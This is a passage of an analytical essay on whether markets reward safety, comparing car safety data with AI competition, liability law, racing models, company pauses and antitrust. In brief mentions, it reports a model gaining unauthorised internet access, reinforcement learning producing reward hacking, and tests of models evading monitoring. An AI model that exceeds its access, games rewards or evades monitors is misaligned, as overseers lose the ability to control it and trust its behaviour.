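Safety features that companies add to win sales mostly protect their customers. The fifth premise of the market argument, that harm falls on the buyer, therefore fits most of the safety features carmakers competed on. Airbags and strong cabins protect people inside the car, and carmakers usually improved both for the driver before the passengers. The driver is usually the person who chose the car, and pedestrians have no say in that choice.

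### Deaths inside and outside the car

Pedestrian deaths in the United States have risen by 72% since 2009, while deaths of people in cars and light trucks have fallen slightly. The table uses death counts and mileage from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Yearly snapshot* (2026).

| | 2009 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people in cars and light trucks | 23,447 | 22,713 | −3% |
| Pedestrian deaths | 4,109 | 7,080 | +72% |
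| Deaths in cars and light trucks per billion miles driven | 7.9 | 6.9 | −12% |
| Pedestrian deaths per billion miles driven | 1.4 | 2.1 | +56% |

*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, 7% fewer than the year before. Total road deaths fell by about the same proportion, so pedestrians still account for nearly one in five.

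The contrast between pedestrian and occupant deaths depends partly on the starting year. Between 1975 and 2009, pedestrian deaths fell by 45% and deaths inside vehicles by only 24%, although carmakers weren't competing to protect pedestrians then either. Something other than competition must have changed around 2009, and vehicle design is only part of what changed.

Vehicles have become taller. A high hood hits a person's chest or head instead of the legs, and it can hide a short person from the driver. IIHS's *Vehicles with higher, more vertical front ends pose greater risk to pedestrians* reports that pickups, SUVs and vans with hoods above 40 inches are about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit than vehicles with low, sloping hoods. *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*, the Colorado transport department's summary of a New York Times investigation, attributes 200 to 400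 pedestrian deaths a year, about 10% of the recent increase, to larger vehicles.

Other estimates differ, partly because they model different changes. *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) calculates that limiting front-end height to 1.25 metres would prevent 509 deaths a year. Tyndall had earlier estimated that 1,084 fewer pedestrians would have died from 2000 to 2019 if SUVs had kept their 2000 share of vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Troubling Tie Between Big Cars and Pedestrian Deaths* (2021). That is only about 54 a year, but it leaves out any growth in the height of each type of vehicle.

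Jackson and colleagues say that the share of pedestrian crashes that kill someone rose from 4% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2024. The 2015 figure is doubtful because the government changed its crash survey the next year, and NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) warns that the old and new estimates aren't comparable. Based on NHTSA's own counts, the share of killed or injured pedestrians who died rose from 6.6% in 2016 to 9% in 2024. This is still a large increase, and it fits the evidence on taller vehicles, although faster roads would have the same effect. NHTSA also reports that 76% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and that hit-and-run drivers cause about a quarter.

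So larger vehicles explain a minority of the rise. But the 10% includes only the harm from vehicles getting bigger, not the lives carmakers might have saved if they had worked as hard on protecting pedestrians as on protecting drivers.

### The weight of the other car

Drivers also face danger from cars that other people chose. Researchers study how weight affects safety by looking at the weight of the other car in a collision, since people don't pick which car hits them. If they compared owners of heavy and light cars instead, differences in how the two groups drive could distort the results.

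Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, found that being hit by a car 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50%. An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, put the increase at 47%, which would raise the chance of a death in a collision from 0.19% to about 0.28%. Duong and Scott found a smaller increase, 31%, in Texas collisions involving cars from the 2015 to 2019 model years. They suggest that newer cars protect people better.

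In ACCESS Magazine, Anderson and Auffhammer explain that when two cars collide, the extra weight of the heavier one protects its occupants about as much as it endangers the people in the other. Collisions between two heavy cars are no safer, on average, than collisions between two light ones.

Duong and Scott's figures give a rough value for that shift. An extra 1,000 pounds changes the risk of death in a collision by 0.034 percentage points. They put the chance of such a collision at 3.1% a year and value a life at $10.7 million:

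0.00034 × 0.031 × $10.7 million ≈ $110 a year

Suppose two drivers could collide only with each other, and the heavier car costs its owner $50 more a year after subtracting the value of the extra space.

| Choice | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy light cars | $0 | $0 |
| Only the first buys a heavy car | +$60 | −$110 |
| Only the second buys a heavy car | −$110 | +$60 |
| Both buy heavy cars | −$50 | −$50 |

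The first driver does better with a heavy car whichever car the second driver has. Buying one gains the first driver $60 if the second car is light, and reduces the loss from $110 to $50 if it is heavy. The same is true for the second driver, so both buy heavy cars. Each pays $50 a year and is no safer than if both had bought light ones. Dario Amodei described the same prisoner's dilemma between AI labs, with an early release in place of a heavy car.

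Telling buyers more could make this worse. Crash ratings give no credit for weight. Duong and Scott estimate that if they did, an extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand for a car by about 20%, on top of whatever buyers already pay for size. Their reasoning is that 1,000 pounds reduces the risk of death nearly twice as much as earning an IIHS award does, so it should add nearly twice the award's effect on sales. (This assumes that an award lowers the risk by 0.018 percentage points. Their text also gives 0.18, which must be a slip, since the risk would have to fall by more than 100%.)

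As people bought heavier cars, the average weight on the road would then rise, making weight more valuable to the next buyer. Duong and Scott calculate that each 100 pounds added to the average would lead people to buy cars 7 pounds heavier, and that the extra danger to others would cost about $213 million a year. A more complete published test would therefore help buyers protect themselves but put other people in more danger, even though published tests are the usual remedy when buyers know too little.

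### Scoring the protection of pedestrians

Raters can also use buyers' concern for their own safety to protect other people. Since it began in 1997, Euro NCAP has fired model heads and legs at the fronts of cars to test how badly the cars would injure a pedestrian. For its first 12 years it published the results as a separate score, and most carmakers did poorly. In 2005 the Citroën C6 became the first car to get full marks for protecting pedestrians, four years after a Renault became the first to get full marks for protecting its occupants.

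In 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian score part of its overall rating and set a minimum pedestrian score for each star level. A company that wanted to advertise five stars then had to protect pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Pedestrian scores improved, but European law had also required some pedestrian protection in new designs since 2005, so the rating can't account for all of the improvement.

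Cars with better Euro NCAP scores seem to kill fewer pedestrians. In a 2013 conference paper, Claus Pastor of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute compared the scores with German accident records. A pedestrian hit by a car that scored 22 points out of 36 was 35% less likely to die than one hit by a car that scored 5.

American raters have done more to help cars avoid pedestrians than to make collisions less deadly. Consumer Reports notes that cars with an IIHS award have technology that can prevent collisions with pedestrians. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Pedestrians* (2026), cars whose automatic brakes detect pedestrians hit 27% fewer pedestrians. These systems may reduce deaths by a smaller percentage, since they have performed poorly in the dark.

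In late 2024 NHTSA decided to use tests like Euro NCAP's and to show on its website which cars pass, but it later postponed this and other changes to its ratings programme by a year. The result won't affect a car's stars, so NHTSA is starting with the kind of separate score that most European carmakers neglected. In September 2024 the agency also proposed a federal standard to make hoods less dangerous to pedestrians' heads, which it expected to save up to 67 lives a year. Myle's *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Are Up 78%* describes the federal standards as still unfinished in 2026.

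### Who bears the harm from AI

AI failures also differ in whom they hurt, and so in how much reason the customer has to pay to prevent them.

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | Customer's reason to pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a court case or writes broken code | The customer | Strong |
| An agent deletes the customer's files | The customer | Strong |
| An agent breaks into another organisation's systems | That organisation | Weak, unless the customer expects to be blamed |
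| Someone uses the model for fraud or a cyberattack | The victims | None for the attacker, weak for everyone else |
| A developer loses control of a model | Potentially everyone | Weak, since one purchase hardly changes the risk |

Fraud and cyberattacks are harder for the market to deal with than heavy cars. People who buy a large SUV don't want to hurt anyone, and they might accept a lower hood if they gave up nothing for it. A criminal who buys access to an AI model wants to do harm, so a model that refuses to help is a worse product for that buyer. Some honest customers may also prefer a model that refuses less, because a security firm that tests its clients' defences needs a model that can work out how to attack them.

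Businesses buy most of this AI and are also the victims of cyberattacks, so they probably want models that criminals can't use. But a business can't get that protection by choosing a safer supplier, in the way that a car buyer is protected by a seat belt even if nobody else has one. Suppose criminals using one company's model cost each of 1,000 businesses $10,000 a year, and a safeguard would prevent this at a cost of $1,000 per business. The businesses would all gain if they all paid for it. But if only one of them moves to a rival that has the safeguard, the criminals keep using the first model, and that business pays $1,000 more and still loses $10,000.

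The market gives outsiders some protection when the fixes they need also help the customer. An AI agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page is less likely to leak its owner's data and less likely to attack somebody else. But much of the work on preventing misuse doesn't help the customer.

### Why Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

Some AI companies make their models less capable in order to protect outsiders. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of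 the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking.

Customers seem unlikely to have asked for this. Security firms would prefer the higher score, and a company that wants help with spreadsheets has no reason to care about either number. In November Moonshot also published the model's weights, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Many of those users won't pay Moonshot anything, so it can't earn much by pleasing them.

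The best demand-based explanation is that large companies avoid suppliers with a reputation for helping criminals, or fear that a government will ban the model after an attack. Those customers would be paying to avoid embarrassment or disruption, but their demand can still lead a company to protect strangers. Moonshot could also have acted for other reasons, such as pressure from regulators or its employees' concern about misuse. Filtering the data makes particular sense for a model with public weights, because users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. The decision shows that a competitive company will sometimes accept a lower score to protect outsiders, but it isn't evidence that buyers rewarded it.

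### Making companies pay through the courts

Defenders of the market reasonably reply that if victims can sue, harm to strangers becomes a cost to the company. Suppose a model causes $50 million of harm a year to people who never bought it, and a safeguard that would prevent the harm costs $20 million. Customers won't pay for the safeguard, but a company that must compensate every victim will install it to save $30 million. The government doesn't have to know which safeguard works, and competition favours the company that finds the cheapest way to prevent harm.

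American law already lets bystanders sue over defective products. In *Elmore v. American Motors*, a 1969 case about a car that crossed the road and hit another car, the California Supreme Court held that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers. The court reasoned that bystanders, unlike buyers, can't inspect the product or choose a different one.

The reply depends on victims being able to win, though. If only one in four could prove a case, the company would expect to pay $12.5 million, less than the cost of the safeguard. The gap between harm and liability can be large for cars. A driver who causes a crash may have to pay for it, but a careful driver generally owes nothing extra for choosing a heavy car. Anderson and Auffhammer write that people can shift risk to others this way "with little recourse for compensation". They estimate that vehicle weight costs other people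 $136 billion a year, measured against a very light car, and propose a tax on fuel or on weight and mileage instead of relying on lawsuits.

In AI, liability should work best when a company's own agent does the damage. If an agent that OpenAI is testing breaks into another company, the victim knows whom to sue, and OpenAI can't blame a criminal user. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

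Victims of misuse are in a much weaker position. They may never learn which model the attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own computer. A court may decide that the criminal, not the developer, caused the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for negligence when the victim had no relationship with the defendant and lost only money, as happens in fraud and many cyberattacks. A victim who won might still struggle to collect from a developer in another country.

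The United States has no federal law on liability for AI harm, so judges apply ordinary rules on negligence and defective products, and are still deciding how well those rules fit. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on whether the app is a product. New transparency laws in California and New York don't help victims much, because only the state can enforce them and they give injured people no new right to sue.

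The European Union dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but it has updated its general law on defective products to cover software, including AI. Member states must apply the new rules to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless, and a court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A company that loses a week's business to an AI-assisted cyberattack will have to rely on national law.

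## Whether customers have rewarded AI companies for safety

Liability can make carelessness expensive, but a company may still be careless if being first is worth more than the damages it would pay. The last premise of the market argument is that safety earns a company more than speed or a low price would.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as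 a disaster.

Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with skimping on precautions. If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, each of the n teams chooses:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or total safety if the result is above 1. At this level, a team that cut its precautions slightly would lose as much from the added risk of disaster as it gained from a better chance of winning. With five teams, a μ of 2 and an e of 1, s is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

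| Teams and enmity | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make the race more dangerous. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own strength and how close their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

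The model has no customers, but they are easy to add. If they rewarded precautions enough to offset half the speed a team loses by taking them, the score would be c − s/2. Teams that didn't know anyone's skill would then choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. With five teams and an e of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Customers therefore wouldn't have to reward safety more than speed to make a race much less dangerous, but they would have to see, before the race ended, how careful each team was being.

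AI companies release one model after another, so customers get repeated chances to react. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), accept that the race to develop AI may never end. They also accept that being first may bring little advantage, because latecomers can benefit from the leader's research. They expect a market to reward responsible development if companies and customers both know how safe the products are, customers act on that knowledge, and companies expect to need customers' goodwill for years.

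Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI than in other industries, and that a close race would weaken them further because companies would lose more with each month they spent testing. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made carelessness expensive. If so, the drug industry's record doesn't show that customers alone would be enough.

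### What business customers pay for

Some businesses did choose Anthropic for safety. Nick Johnston, an executive at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure than its rivals'. Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers preferred Claude because they trusted it to work.

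But Kahn concludes that businesses chose Claude largely because it was better at the work they needed done, above all writing code. The design company Figma chose Claude for a product that turns typed instructions into working prototypes. Microsoft found it better than OpenAI's models at handling spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to build a system that compiles clinical trial reports in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks.

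Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors figures in summer 2025 that put their revenue from businesses that build on their models at $3.1 billion and $2.9 billion, respectively. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter, though OpenAI disputes the numbers. Neither comparison shows how far customers chose Claude for its safety rather than for better code. Claude also cost considerably more than rival models. Kahn explains that businesses were paying for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, and might stop paying the higher price as the models became more alike.

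A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The State of AI* (2025), suggests why reliability sells. Of the respondents whose organisations used AI, 51% said it had caused at least one bad result, and nearly a third of all respondents reported problems from inaccurate answers. Businesses have experienced the problems unreliable AI causes, but not an AI catastrophe.

Some of the security that customers pay for also protects people who aren't customers. Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. This screening makes it harder to trick Claude into revealing a bank's secrets, and it also blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

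Customers lose something they want when a company keeps a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

### When users had a reason to leave

Consumers can change chatbots in minutes, so a scandal should quickly show whether they care about safety. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the government cut Anthropic off, and that night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

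The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 37% that day and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. On Saturday, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, and its downloads fell 13%. Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps.

Users can evidently punish a company for conduct they dislike. But they were reacting to a dispute about war and surveillance, not to evidence that one chatbot was safer than another, and the news coverage gave Claude free publicity. A bad weekend in one country may not have done lasting damage to ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The Pentagon, also a large customer, wanted fewer restrictions and dropped the supplier that insisted on keeping them.

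The Grok scandal a month earlier seems to have attracted users. In early January, people on Elon Musk's social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The app-tracking firm Apptopia found that Grok's daily downloads rose by about half in the first days of the scandal. Some new users may have been curious, but others presumably wanted the images. The people in the photographs suffered most of the harm. X tightened its restrictions in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation.

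OpenAI's disclosures later in 2026 are a poor test of whether customers reward safety. Meta's and Anthropic's models had misbehaved in similar ways, so worried customers had no obviously safer company to move to.

People who distrust AI in general keep using it. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use kept rising. Airlines avoid reminding customers of danger, but Anthropic has tried to use people's worries about AI to attract customers. One of its TV ads showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he had thought it was satire, and Gioino thinks the ad made every AI company look dangerous, including Anthropic.

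### Safety policies spread, then weakened

Rivals copied Anthropic's 2023 safety policy without any obvious pressure from customers. OpenAI published its own version within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments to publish similar policies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since made important promises depend on what their rivals do.

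| Company | First policy | Later change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026: dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short | Stopping alone would not help while rivals carried on |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025: said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The rival's release would already have changed the risk |
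| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025: said it might follow its policy only if other companies adopted similar ones | One company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them |

These reasons fit the racing model, in which each team takes fewer precautions because it expects the others to do the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to commit itself to limits alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

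The companies kept some safety commitments. OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks from its models. Promises to publish have lasted better than promises to stop work on a model, possibly because a report costs far less.

Even a policy that a company keeps can have a drawback. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, later wrote Fathom's article *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* with Andrew Freedman. It warns that voluntary rules can reduce political support for binding ones by making companies look accountable when they aren't.

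### Pauses and common limits

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

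In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had set out to make AI companies compete on safety. He had since changed his mind about how much competition could achieve, and now thought the companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown.

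On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his comment that a six-week delay is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead. The actual loss should be a little smaller, because smaller experiments continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

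A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind competitors.

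A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't specify the first limit or when it would take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which is another way of expressing perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. A lower loss means better predictions. But he objected to using loss alone, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

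| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Companies could game the measure, much as some carmakers designed cars to pass particular crash tests, and they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to earn rewards in unintended ways. Kaplan favors combining several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

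OpenAI also took a risk by publishing its figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In the racing model, knowing where competitors stand usually raises the danger, but the model leaves out the possibility that rivals might use this knowledge to check whether everyone is keeping to an agreement.

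These requests for common limits are hard to reconcile with the last premise. If customers rewarded caution enough, a company that paused would gain on its rivals and wouldn't need them to pause too. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Prospectuses list many risks that never happen, but this warning is consistent with what the leaders of both companies have said.

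The companies aren't neutral, though, because the leaders keep their lead if everyone slows down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would protect large companies from newcomers. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the delayed training was due to start, and that Anthropic kept releasing products customers pay for, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

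Some of the evidence is more favourable to competition. Both companies chose to pause, and investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic for it. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which looks like the race to the top Anthropic hoped for, even if customers did little to cause it. The companies can also believe, without contradiction, that competition makes ordinary products more reliable and that the most powerful models need common limits. Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed while sharing safety standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

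### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, even when the rivals mean well. Courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically, but they usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against the harm. An agreement to delay better AI models could resemble either one. It might prevent accidents, but customers would also get better products later than they would under competition.

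In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They settled the case by promising to stop. Competition law helped the people who breathed the exhaust, because it prevented companies from jointly delaying an improvement.

In a later case, decided in 1978, the Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought an industry needed an exception should ask Congress for one.

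Askell and colleagues saw no need for companies to stop competing on research. They wanted rivals to agree only on an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. The 2026 proposals go further, because limiting the capabilities of models restricts the research itself.

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). So at least a few customers oppose a slowdown enough to sue. They may struggle to win, because courts generally look for evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements. Rivals are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would restrict competition.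 A signed agreement on limits would give future plaintiffs a stronger case.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Political support doesn't remove the legal risk. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but Mint reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval doesn't by itself excuse an illegal agreement. If Congress set the limits, companies could obey them without agreeing on anything with their rivals.
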